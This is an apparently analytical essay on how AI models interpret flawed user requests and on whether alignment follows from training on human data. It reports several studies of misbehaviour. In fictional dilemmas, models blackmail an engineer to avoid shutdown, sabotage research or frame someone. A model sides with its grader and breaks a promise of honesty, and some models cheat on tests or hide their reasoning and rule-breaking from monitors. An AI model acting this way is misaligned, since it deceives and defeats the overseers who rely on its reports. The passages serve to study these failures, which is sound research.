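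In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version of the Spec, Mowshowitz accepts that a system has to follow the spirit of people's requests to work well, and that language models are good at this. Mowshowitz's broader worry is that as systems become more capable, following the spirit of a request may turn into doing whatever the system calculates to be best. Mowshowitz compares this to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots reason their way from rules about protecting people to steering the future of humanity.

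One reply is that literal compliance can go against the user's wishes too. The programmer wants a working program, and an agent that reinstalls the package obeys the instruction without helping to get the program working.

A second reply is that the assistant can change the means but keep the end. The user in the cold room wanted to be warm and chose 30 only because of a belief about furnaces. The distinction helps, but people sometimes care about what looks like a means. The tourist in Tulli and colleagues' example may have been looking forward to the walk that a metro ride would replace.

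The assistant can also tell the user what it has done. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI counted withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie by omission, unless somebody with the authority to do so had told the assistant to withhold it. That rule makes it hard to justify silently setting the dial to 21. The assistant could instead explain that it chose 21 because this furnace heats at one speed, and offer to set the dial to 30 if the user wants the room that hot. The user can then object, and the dial is easy to turn again.

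For actions that are harder to undo, the 2025 version required the assistant to ask before going beyond what the user had agreed to, even if going further seemed to be in the user's interest. Explaining afterwards was not enough. But OpenAI also warned that people who must confirm every trivial step may start to confirm everything automatically.

If the user hears the explanation and still wants 30 degrees, the assistant should set the dial to 30. The user's answer is new evidence about their goal, and in any case they are entitled to a hot room. Deferring to the user limits how far the assistant can reinterpret a request, but it doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz, who worries that a very capable system might not accept the user's decision when it is confident that the decision rests on an error.

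### Flawed instructions in real coding sessions

Ruan and colleagues studied how often programmers give flawed instructions, using SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. After removing repetitive sessions, they randomly picked 100 with more than eight turns and had people with software expertise read them. In 53 sessions the user's instruction was complete and correct. In 24 it left out something necessary, in 14 it contained something materially wrong, and in 9 it did both.

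Forty-seven percent of the sessions involved a flawed instruction. In about half of these, though, the user had only left something out, which people often do without holding any false belief. The rate may also be lower in shorter sessions, since a flawed first instruction can make a session longer.

The readers then sorted the 47 flawed sessions by what the agent did:

| What the agent did | Sessions | Share |
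|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked a question but accepted the user's mistaken picture of the problem | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognized the gap and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

With only 47 sessions, the true rate of successful adaptation could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 33 percent, and even 33 percent is low. Literal compliance would not have been enough in any of the sessions, but this is largely true by definition, because an instruction counted as flawed only if it omitted or misstated something the task required.

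In the 16 sessions with unhelpful questions, the agents noticed that something was unclear, but their questions were about details within the user's account of the problem. "Do you want the thermostat at 30?" stays within the user's account in the same way. Asking such a question looks cautious and follows the norm of checking with the user, but the agent still doesn't learn what the user needs.

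The readers also judged where each flaw came from. In 25 sessions, the user had seen only part of the project or of the system it ran on. In 17, the user's preferences, experience or expertise had led them to misinterpret what they saw. In the other five, the flaw had nothing to do with the user's state of mind. A programmer who hasn't checked which environment is active may understand environments well and lack only that one fact. The valve theorist's mistake is more like the 17, because the theorist can see the whole thermostat and still misunderstand it. Most of the flawed sessions are therefore better evidence about missing information than about lay concepts.

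The sessions can't show why the agents failed. An agent that reinstalls a package may lack knowledge of environments, or may fail to infer what the programmer believes. It may also have both pieces of information and fail to connect them.

### Scenarios built around a false belief

For a more controlled test, Ruan and colleagues created 390 scenarios: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. They took the real situation and the user's background from existing datasets. A language model then generated what the user had seen, what they wrongly believed and what they asked for. It also generated ten turns in which the simulated user acts on the belief and sees the results. Another model rated the scenarios for plausibility and consistency. The researchers revised any with low ratings and discarded those that still failed after five attempts.

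In one of the culture scenarios, a Western home cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water as if it were concentrated stock, expecting it to work like the instant miso and curry paste they have used before. InternLM, an open model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the cook had misunderstood the paste and suggested a better way to prepare it.

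Ruan and colleagues call InternLM's kind of answer "premise-blind repair". Suggesting egg yolk to make oil and water mix takes some knowledge of cooking, but the model applied this knowledge to the wrong question, much as the engineer's assistant uses good engineering to hold a room at 30 degrees.

The researchers tested six models in two ways. When they asked a model directly, they gave it only the request and an instruction to help. They asked the same model in separate calls what the user believed and what the user's background was, but it couldn't see those answers while writing its solution. When they told a model to infer beliefs first, it had to work out the user's belief and background and use them in its solution, all in one answer. A checklist of yes-or-no points for each scenario produced a score from 0 to 100.

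These are the scores for solutions to the software problems. The last two columns show results when the model also saw five or ten turns of the user's history:

| Model | Asked directly | Told to infer beliefs first | With 5 turns | With 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.00 | 39.31 | 58.33 | 68.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.30 | 28.28 | 53.11 | 63.99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.75 | 52.91 | 56.60 | 62.70 |
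| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.84 | 27.57 | 47.54 | 60.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.41 | 9.25 | 30.60 | 39.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 2.87 | 4.69 | 17.01 | 24.50 |

Across the four subjects, telling a model to infer the user's beliefs first raised its solution score in 22 of 24 comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, an average of 13 points. The two exceptions were Qwen3.5-9B on software, where the drop was negligible, and Claude Sonnet 5 on personal preferences. Claude Sonnet 5's score for identifying the user's belief rose from 39.44 to 45.83, but its solution score fell from 31.87 to 27.49, so identifying beliefs more accurately doesn't always lead to better help.

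The six models don't include the strongest available at the time. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1, and either might have done better.

### What raised the scores

Telling a model to think about the user's beliefs also makes it think for longer, and that alone could improve its answer. Ruan and colleagues therefore tested models with an instruction to reason step by step that didn't mention beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 24 across the four subjects when asked directly, 26 when it reasoned step by step, and 37 when it inferred beliefs first. Qwen3.8-27B also scored about 10 points higher when it inferred beliefs than when it reasoned step by step. Longer reasoning alone therefore explains little of the improvement.

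In another experiment, the researchers gave models the user's belief and background instead of making them infer these. Correct information generally improved the solutions. But when the researchers shuffled the information, pairing each user with a belief and background from another scenario, every model's average score fell below its baseline.

The shuffled beliefs are a useful control because they show that the content of the belief matters, not just the presence of text about the user. They also show that a model given a wrong account of its user may rely on it and do worse than with no account. However, a randomly assigned belief is often about a different subject, so it may confuse a model in ways that a slightly mistaken belief about the right subject would not.

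A more serious limitation is that the user is wrong in every scenario. Asking a model to state what its user believes may prompt it to look for a mistake. An assistant that doubted every user would probably do well on this test but be tiresome to use, since just over half of the real coding sessions had nothing wrong with the instruction. To measure unwarranted doubt, the test would also need scenarios in which the user is right and the assistant should do as they ask.

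The scoring also favors answers that mention the mistake. The researchers told the model that wrote the checklists that an answer must explicitly refute any misconception, so an agent that silently switched to the right Python environment could lose points even though the program now worked. This requirement fits the norm of telling the user what has happened, but some of the gain could come from models mentioning the mistake more often without solving more problems.

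The grader was a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the six models tested. Human experts who checked 300 answers agreed with its solution grades 83 percent of the time, so using it probably didn't distort the results much. But this agreement shows only that the grader applied the checklists roughly as people would, not that the user would have found the answers helpful.

No real users took part in these scenarios. Human raters rated the invented histories' realism at about 3.9 out of 5, but a language model may invent the kinds of misconception that language models easily recognize. Real users may also leave out the detail that would reveal their mistake, or argue when an assistant corrects them.

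The user's history produced the largest gains, but it is hard to tell how much of them came from a better model of the user. The six models received the history only together with an instruction to infer the user's beliefs, so there is no comparison with models given the history alone. A history can also reveal the real problem directly. If the programmer reinstalls the package and gets the same error, that is evidence about the computer as well as about the programmer.

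Results from another model, MiniMax-M2.1, suggest that this made a difference. When the history it saw in the software scenarios increased from no turns to ten, its solution score rose from 29.48 to 61.51, but its score for identifying the user's belief rose only from 56.93 to 60.44. So the history seems to have given it information mainly about the software. In the preference scenarios, its solution score rose from 34.60 to 74.28 and its belief score from 36.37 to 54.17, which makes sense because a problem about someone's preferences is largely about that person.

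### Knowledge, user models and their use

An assistant may handle a request built on a mistaken concept badly because it lacks the expert's knowledge, because its user model is wrong, or because it has an accurate user model and doesn't use it. Each problem needs a different remedy. More training in software won't help an agent that already knows about Python environments but doesn't try to infer why the programmer wants to reinstall the package.

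The clearest evidence that assistants don't always use their models of users comes from comparing direct requests for a solution with requests that ask for the user's beliefs first. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same information about each software problem in both cases, but its solution score was 15 points higher when it was asked for beliefs first. That instruction added no facts about software or the user beyond the hint that beliefs might matter, so much of what the model needed was already available to it when it was asked directly.

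Ruan and colleagues cite *SimpleToM*, an earlier test by Gu and others, as one of the few efforts to study this gap. It examines whether models can use the beliefs they infer in a story to predict and judge what a character does, and its subtitle describes a gap between explicit inference and implicit application. Zhang's role-playing models had a similar weakness. They could correctly report that a character didn't know Spanish and still let the character act on what the Spanish speakers had said.

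Assistants' models of their users are often inaccurate too. When the six models had to identify the user's belief without any history, their average scores within each subject ranged from 13.58 to 72.74. Giving them the correct belief generally helped, which it would not have done if they had already inferred and used it.

A small model can also benefit from a user model that another model has produced. Ruan and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B beliefs and backgrounds that several other models had inferred, and its solutions improved in most cases, by 12.59 points for culture. They selected these inferences by their scores, so the result is closer to a best case than to what would happen in practice. But it suggests that Qwen3-8B could solve these problems better than it did on its own, and that its poor model of the user limited its solutions.

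It is less certain how much of the remaining failure is due to missing knowledge. Ruan and colleagues suggest that most models did better on software and culture than on preferences and education because they know more about software and culture. This fits the belief scores, since all six models identified the user's belief better in software than in education. But when asked directly for a solution, five of the six did worse in software than in education. In software, the models seem to have understood the user better but either couldn't solve the problem or didn't connect it with what the user believed.

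Keeping a record of what a user believes separate from a record of what is true might help with some of these failures. *UserHarness* (2026) describes a method that does this. If something changes while the user is watching, the method updates both records. If the user is out of the room, or a message goes to somebody else, the record of the user's belief does not change. The method then predicts the user's actions from what they believe and want, even when those beliefs are false.

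This method suits mistakes that come from missing information, the most common kind in the coding sessions. If an agent switches environments while the programmer is away, the record will show that the programmer still expects the old one. But the record alone doesn't explain why a person who sees an error about a module concludes that a package is missing. The valve theorist has watched the thermostat for years without missing anything, so a record of what they have seen would not reveal their theory.

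Training can make models better at using what they infer. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 6,522 further scenarios. The model had to write down the user's belief and background before its solution. The solution counted for 40 percent of the reward, the belief and the background for 25 percent each, and following the required format for 10 percent. With ten turns of history, the model's solution score rose from 25.67 to 33.74 for software and from 47.45 to 58.25 for preferences. It also rose from 24.82 to 33.84 for culture, although none of the training scenarios were about culture, so the model seems to have learned something more general than the answers to particular kinds of problem.

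In one of the software problems, a developer can't open a database from the command line and blames incorrect paths to the security certificates. Before training, the model accepted this diagnosis and recommended tidying up the paths. After training, it found that the program wasn't passing the security settings to the database tool, and recommended passing them explicitly.

Even after this improvement, the small model was still well behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The training scenarios also came from the same process as the test scenarios, and that process always produces a mistaken user. A model trained this way could learn to look for a hidden mistake in every request, even when a developer really does have the wrong certificate paths.

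## What alignment by default needs from human data

Ruan and colleagues trained a small model specifically to use what it inferred about its users. Alignment by default is the hypothesis that such special training is unnecessary, because a system trained in the ordinary way on enough human data, such as text people have written and ratings they have given, will end up trying to do what people want. Because the system gets its concepts from people, the hypothesis may seem to depend on the sharing requirement. Separating the steps of the argument helps show whether it does.

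### Wentworth's argument

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth imagines that AI keeps developing as it has, with more data, more computing power and a lot of trial and error, and asks whether aligned AI could come out of this anyway. The argument that it could has three premises:

1. A system that predicts the world well enough will learn the concepts that human values depend on, in a form that is easy to pick out.
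2. A modest amount of further training will get the system to pursue those values.
3. The system will keep pursuing them as it becomes more powerful and helps to build its successors.

The first premise requires more than good predictions. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they do, so in one sense it would contain their values. But nobody could direct it to pursue those values without first finding them in the simulation. Wentworth gives a simpler example of the same difficulty in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar by continuing to swim in the same direction while the concentration rises, and tumbling and setting off in a random direction when it doesn't. Biologists describe this as collecting information and making decisions, but they have no general method for inferring the cell's goals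 from a model of its chemistry.

Neural networks seem to be easier to read. In networks trained only to predict, researchers have found single neurons, or directions in the internal activity, that respond to trees. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever makes a difference far away. The exact position of a molecule in a tree has no noticeable effect on someone across a field, because the movement of the air masks it. A network with limited capacity therefore does better to store the summary. Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and human values to be part of that summary, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. He gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will represent human values in some simple way.

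The second premise is harder to satisfy, because any data about what people want is an imperfect proxy for what they want. Suppose users rate a heating assistant every evening. They usually give high ratings when they have been comfortable, but some also do so when the display shows the temperature they asked for, however the room feels. The assistant could fit these ratings by learning exactly what makes people give them, including their mistakes, or fit them nearly as well by using the model of human comfort it already has.

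Wentworth hopes that training will lead to the second solution if the data is noisy, since the system then gains little from working out how people produced the data. The data has to be good enough for the system to learn that human values are relevant, but too poor for it to learn what the raters actually respond to. Wentworth warns that there may be no data that meets both conditions. If developers can try different kinds of training and keep whatever seems to work, he puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent, assuming that the first premise is true. The failure he most expects is deception, by which he means that developers end up selecting systems that look as if they are doing what people want, even if no system intends to deceive them.

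Multiplying the two estimates gives between 7 and 14 percent, and Wentworth's overall figure is about 10 percent. He suggests perhaps half that for the long term. He doesn't expect the method to be reliable enough to use repeatedly on stronger systems, so the first aligned AI would have to find better ways to align its successors. A system that only tries to look helpful would build a successor that is better at looking helpful, and people couldn't be sure which kind of system they had started with.

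These are one person's guesses from 2020. Even if the first premise were certain, the short-term estimate would rise only to between 10 and 20 percent. On Wentworth's figures, then, evidence that models understand people well can't make alignment by default likely unless the second premise also becomes more plausible.

### Values and their inputs

Wentworth later became more confident in the narrower claim that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, whether or not the values themselves are. The inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, friends and warm rooms, and the values are how people rank different arrangements of them.

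In the cold room, the inputs include the air and wall temperatures and the amount of fuel the furnace burns, all of which any good model of the house would contain. But how much fuel the user would burn to be comfortable ten minutes sooner is a fact about the user. An engineer from another planet would have no reason to represent it, no matter how well they understood furnaces.

The narrower claim makes the first premise easier to accept but requires more of the second. If the system has only the inputs and not a ready-made summary of human values, further training must also teach it how people weigh one thing against another. Human text contains plenty of evidence about this, and the chat models that Wynn and colleagues tested had already learned much of what people condemn. But a system that has to learn more from ratings also has more opportunity to learn the raters' mistakes.

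### The version for language models

Wentworth's essay predates today's assistants. A newer version of the argument starts from what Anthropic in 2026 called the persona selection model. According to this model, a network trained to predict human text becomes something like an author who can write many characters, real and fictional, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. The three premises are then that human text teaches the network what honest and kind people are like, that further training selects such a character, and that the character stays the same as the system becomes more capable.

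One attraction of this version is that it explains how a modest amount of training could be enough. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026), which is critical of the approach, explains this by comparing a network to a market in which traders bet on what comes next in a text. Traders who predict well grow rich and gain more influence over the network's output. By the end of the first stage of training, only traders who predict plausible human writing have any money left. Developers then show the network a few examples of a helpful assistant. These examples don't have to rule out every strange continuation, because the traders who would have bet on those are already broke. The examples only have to move money from traders who expect a grumpy refusal to traders who expect a willing answer.

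The same picture helps explain why, in experiments, training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in many others, and why training one on archaic bird names can make it answer unrelated questions in Victorian prose. These traits tend to occur together in human writing. Bostock accepts that selecting a character seems to work for current models, and that concepts such as "helpful" are fairly easy to train for.

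The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* (2025) calls personas an especially tractable way to steer how AIs behave outside the situations they were trained on. The paper also studies malicious personas, since whatever spreads a good trait from a few examples could also spread a bad one. It argues for using human data skillfully, which is a weaker claim than saying ordinary training will be enough.

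### Four meanings of "learning" a concept

When the first premise says that a system learns its users' concepts, it could mean any of four things. They run from weakest to strongest in this table:

| The user's concept is | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Someone could work out from the system how the user would apply it | The mood of a grandmother's ghost |
| Translatable | The system's better model can express when it really applies | Depression, if it is a weighted sum of separate problems |
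| Operative | The system uses it to choose what to do | A comfortable room |
| Exclusive | The system has no other concept for the same thing | The valve theory, in an assistant that knows no other |

Even Wentworth's first premise requires a concept simple enough for further training to find. A simulation of every molecule would make people's values recoverable in principle, but no training process could find them there.

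To pursue people's values, a system also needs to translate them into its own model. If the heating assistant could predict what its user would say about the room but couldn't connect this with the room itself, training could direct it only toward getting the user to say the right things. This is the problem with the human simulator that Christiano and his colleagues described.

The second premise also requires some human concept to be operative, because a system can't pursue something that plays no part in its choices. But the system needs that concept only to judge results, and it can use any other concepts that work to predict how to bring them about. In the cold room, the assistant has to judge success by the user's comfort, but it can plan with the engineer's theory of the furnace.

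Intent alignment may require only one operative concept, "what this user wants". The assistant can look up everything else in its user model, including whether the user cares about fuel. This corresponds to Christiano's de dicto reading of "trying to do what H wants". People constantly think about what others want in order to predict them, so it would be hard to predict human text well without the concept, even though Christiano admits that it is imprecise. Wentworth's argument is about human values in general, a larger target. A system that pursued those might overrule a user whose request seemed to conflict with them.

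The third premise requires the translation to keep working as the system's model of the world improves. When de Blanc's agent discovered a fifth place in its corridor, it had to work out again which place its goal referred to. A system that learns new physics or medicine has to work out again what each thing its users care about corresponds to in its new model.

No premise requires the system to have only its users' concepts, and the first premise practically rules that out. A system that had only the valve theory could not predict what engineers write, or how long a furnace takes to warm a house. So the argument can still hold when the system's concepts are more expert than its users'. It fails where a concept has no translation, as with the ghost, and it is less secure where the translation has to cover things that no human data describes.

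### Understanding without caring

An AI clever enough to be dangerous would presumably understand what its makers meant, but that understanding wouldn't give it a reason to do what they meant. It is therefore not a reason to stop worrying, though some people have taken it as one. Telling the system to "do what we mean" only helps if it is already trying to follow the meaning of what people tell it. Developers also can't wait until the system is clever enough to work out the right goal for itself, because if its early goals are slightly wrong, it will use its later understanding to pursue those.

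In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a machine called the Outcome Pump makes events turn out as its user describes. It has a regret button to prevent nasty surprises, and it treats any future in which someone presses the button as extremely bad. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them before they can press it. This prevents the button press but not the kind of outcome the button was meant to guard against. In a later note, Yudkowsky explained that the difficulty concerns an AI's goals, and that an AI may be perfectly able to predict what people value.

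A defender of alignment by default can accept all of this, because it counts against the first premise only if someone mistakes that premise for the whole argument. The defender can also reply that the objection often assumes programmers must write down a goal before their system understands anything. Language models now learn from human text how people reason about right and wrong before developers train their behavior. By then, "what the user means" may already be a simple target for that training.

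In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett raised a related question. GPT-4 seemed to follow people's directions and stay within moral limits fairly well, so he asked whether some prominent pessimists should conclude that aligning AI with human values was easier than they had thought. He stressed that he wasn't accusing them of having predicted that AIs wouldn't understand human values. The disagreement is about how much it helps to have that understanding available inside the system, and the history of predictions can't settle much about that.

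Experiments on later models show that a model can understand values without acting on them, though training can narrow this gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where the AI could protect itself or its goals by, for example, blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. It understood the situation equally well under either name, but its training had tied good behavior partly to the Claude character.

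They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, then asked them about values using both "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" The answers differed, and the difference remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently describe the character its developers want without fully adopting it. In the table's terms, the concept of how Claude should behave was recoverable from these models but only partly operative.

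### Siding with the grader

Wentworth's second premise fails if a system learns to pursue the process that produced its ratings. For a few years this worry was mainly theoretical, because a system that aims for a high score behaves like one that aims to help as long as helping earns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

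They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one long period of reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve the model's abilities, and the versions had received no safety training. In such training, a program called a grader scores the model's work. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles, textbooks and papers. One copy read that graders reward one way of doing things and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If *f* is one of the two ways of doing things, the measure is

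gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the leadership doesn't − rate of *f* when the leadership prefers *f* and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The two copies matter because exposure to a lot of text about *f* might make any model use it more. That effect would raise both rates, so it would mostly cancel out of the gap.

The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognize it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a trap and wrote the code the user wanted. A model that learned the same information from documents has less reason to doubt it.

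They began with coding style, such as whether to write a loop in the ordinary way or a more compact form. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader grew between the early and late versions, although the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everybody.

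Honesty gave a more worrying result. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which the two versions broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
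| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A misunderstanding of what its developers wanted can't explain this pattern, because the same documents stated what they wanted. The difference between the rates matters more than the size of each. In the early version, both sets of documents brought the rate well below its previous level, and the researchers suspect this is because honesty comes up so often in both.

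To check the method, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, one to flatter users, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter the leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy showed its largest gap in favor of the party it had learned to flatter. Redwood Research had separately trained the same open model to cheat on programming tests. The cheating version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, which Redwood made from a different open model, differed far less from its original. According to the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, this matched Redwood's impression that the second model had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

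The o3 versions were unfinished, so these results don't show how often a released assistant sides with an imagined grader. But they weaken the hope that noisy data would keep a system from modeling the process that scores it. A program that checks whether code passes its tests is much more consistent than a human rater, and a model trained on text about AI research has already learned a good deal of information about graders. I expect the conditions Wentworth described to become harder to meet as models become more capable and companies use more training of this kind.

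More varied training, the usual remedy when a system has learned the wrong goal, may not help here. If developers add tasks where the old grader was mistaken and score those correctly, a model that follows the grader will do well on them too, still by following the grader. Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against a particular kind of misbehavior may only change the model's beliefs about what graders reward. Motives other than wanting a high score would also survive such training, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several closely related ones are at least as plausible.

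The damage could stay contained. One commenter on Bostock's essay observes that rewards for short tasks don't seem to lead models to strong conclusions about how the future should go, and expects that developers could train a very strong coding model to pursue many different long-term aims without making it worse at coding. Højmark and colleagues also describe siding with the grader as something a model does in certain kinds of situations. A model might try to please users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only when a task resembles its training.

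Giving the assistant better or worse concepts would not fix this problem. Suppose the heating assistant has learned that graders reward it for making the display match the request. It will set the dial to 30 even if it knows that the user holds the valve theory and wants to be comfortable at 21, and it would do the same if it held the valve theory itself.

### Concepts that no person has

An assistant can know more than its user and still have learned everything it knows from other people. In that case, human text contains both the lay concept and the expert one, often with an explanation of how they are related. Bostock's objection concerns systems that surpass every human expert. No text describes how a kind superintelligence behaves, so the network has to extrapolate from characters who were never superintelligent.

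Bostock shows where the extrapolation comes in using the example of a robot that finds a baby in its path while making coffee. The model generates possible actions and then chooses among them. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby out of the way, or will reject the idea if it comes up. Reinforcement learning makes the model better at both steps. Eventually its options may include actions that it can describe only in concepts no person has ever had. Bostock uses made-up words to ask what a virtuous character from 2026 would think of such actions, a question that human data can't answer.

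People also meet new concepts, and their values develop as they learn. Bostock expects a model's values to develop differently because it learns differently, mostly by solving mathematics and programming problems for reward. In the comments, Bostock compares this to shooting a paintball at a wall in the dark and then having a friend shoot an arrow at the same wall. You can expect the arrow to miss the paint without knowing where the paint landed. Bostock adds that theorems about natural latents don't help, because they assume two agents that make the same predictions, and a superintelligence would predict much better than people do.

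That last point is a little too strong, because the agents need to agree only about the parts of the world that the concept connects, as they can with room temperature. AlphaZero is also an encouraging case. New concepts don't change a system's goal if they only give it new ways to reach that goal, and none of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts changed what counts as winning.

New concepts cause more trouble when they separate things that had always gone together, as when a treatment restores a depressed patient's sleep but not their enjoyment. An assistant can explain that choice in terms the patient understands and ask what they want. Asking would be little use for a discovery that takes years to explain.

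The replies to Bostock focus on how a system would reach that point. One commenter notes that people who made themselves more intelligent would have no examples to follow either, so the comparison with human growth depends on the method of growth. Another doubts that a model would ever suddenly realize it has become superintelligent and have to guess how such a being behaves, because training would have shaped its motives all along and they would mostly persist. This commenter is more worried about a character that only pretended to be good until it had enough power to stop.

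A more technical reply concerns how much reinforcement learning can change a model. In a common form of it, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The original character produced all of these attempts, so in a sense training only selects among things it already does. If training favors attempts that the character would have made once in a thousand tries, it has applied about 10 bits of selection, which can make dangerous behavior at most about a thousand times more likely. This limit is reassuring for a single round, but selection accumulates over many rounds, and the model may come to regularly make attempts that the original character would almost never have made.

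The most practical reply is to put the problem off for as long as possible. Developers could aim for AI safety researchers at about human level, whose characters appear in human text, and have large numbers of them work on aligning anything stronger. Wentworth's argument takes the same step to get from one aligned system to long-term alignment. This reduces what human data has to provide, but it makes the whole plan depend on the second premise. If that premise is false, researchers that only look aligned would do the most important work.

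### How far alignment training generalizes

The discussion so far doesn't settle whether motives that developers train into a model in one kind of situation will carry over to others. Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence. They first asked why Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed people in fictional dilemmas, and concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with nothing about using tools to act on its own. In the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from human text, where stories that open this way often include a badly behaved AI.

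So the model had learned from human data what good conduct is, but it had also learned to expect an AI in its position to behave badly. This counts against alignment by default in the strict sense, and it also suggested changing the data as a remedy.

The researchers compared several kinds of further training by how often the model misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads:

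| Further training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

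Examples of good behavior did little by themselves, but examples that included good reasons did much more. The advice is the most interesting case because in training a person has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, while in the tests the model has the dilemma and has to act. The improvement still carried over, which suggests that the model judges other people's conduct and its own with at least some of the same concepts. The second premise requires this kind of transfer, in which a concept the model could already use to describe good behavior becomes one that it acts on.

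Those 3 million tokens took so much work to produce that it is hard to call this ordinary training. Claude wrote the dilemmas and answers from sections of its constitution, then rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent, hardly better than with no further training.

Another drawback of training on dilemmas close to the tests was that it improved scores on those tests but not on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Developers who keep whatever seems to work could easily have been satisfied with this training, which is close to the failure that Wentworth expected from trial and error.

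In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although none of them were about blackmail. The researchers found that such gains survived reinforcement learning, but they tested this on tasks that reward harmless behavior, so the training pushed in the same direction as the documents. The o3 versions had gone through training that rewards success at a task, and testing whether good character survives that would be much harder. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) also did not test whether improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

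Some indirect evidence suggests that they can last. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports improvements each time. The training of those models also changed in many other ways, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from these methods.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful account from the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues looked for the methods that generalized best and found that most of the obvious ones did not generalize well, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Lindsey could also consider newer models, and mentions cases in which Claude and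 other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions that violated their instructions.

Failures of this kind are getting harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes reveals less about how it reached a decision. Trial and error works only if developers can recognize the errors, so Lindsey's team now puts more of its effort into monitoring models' internal activity.

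None of these experiments tested a user with a mistaken concept. A model and its developers can agree completely about what blackmail is, so the only thing in doubt is whether the model will refrain from it. When a user says "set it to 30", the assistant has to care about the user's comfort and also infer that comfort is the aim, because the request mentions only a number. Developers could train a model on requests whose aim is easy to translate into expert terms, such as warmth, and then test it on requests whose aim is harder to translate, such as a patient's wish to be less depressed. If the model still served the person's aim, that would be evidence that training had directed it at what users want, and not just at the kinds of request it was trained on.
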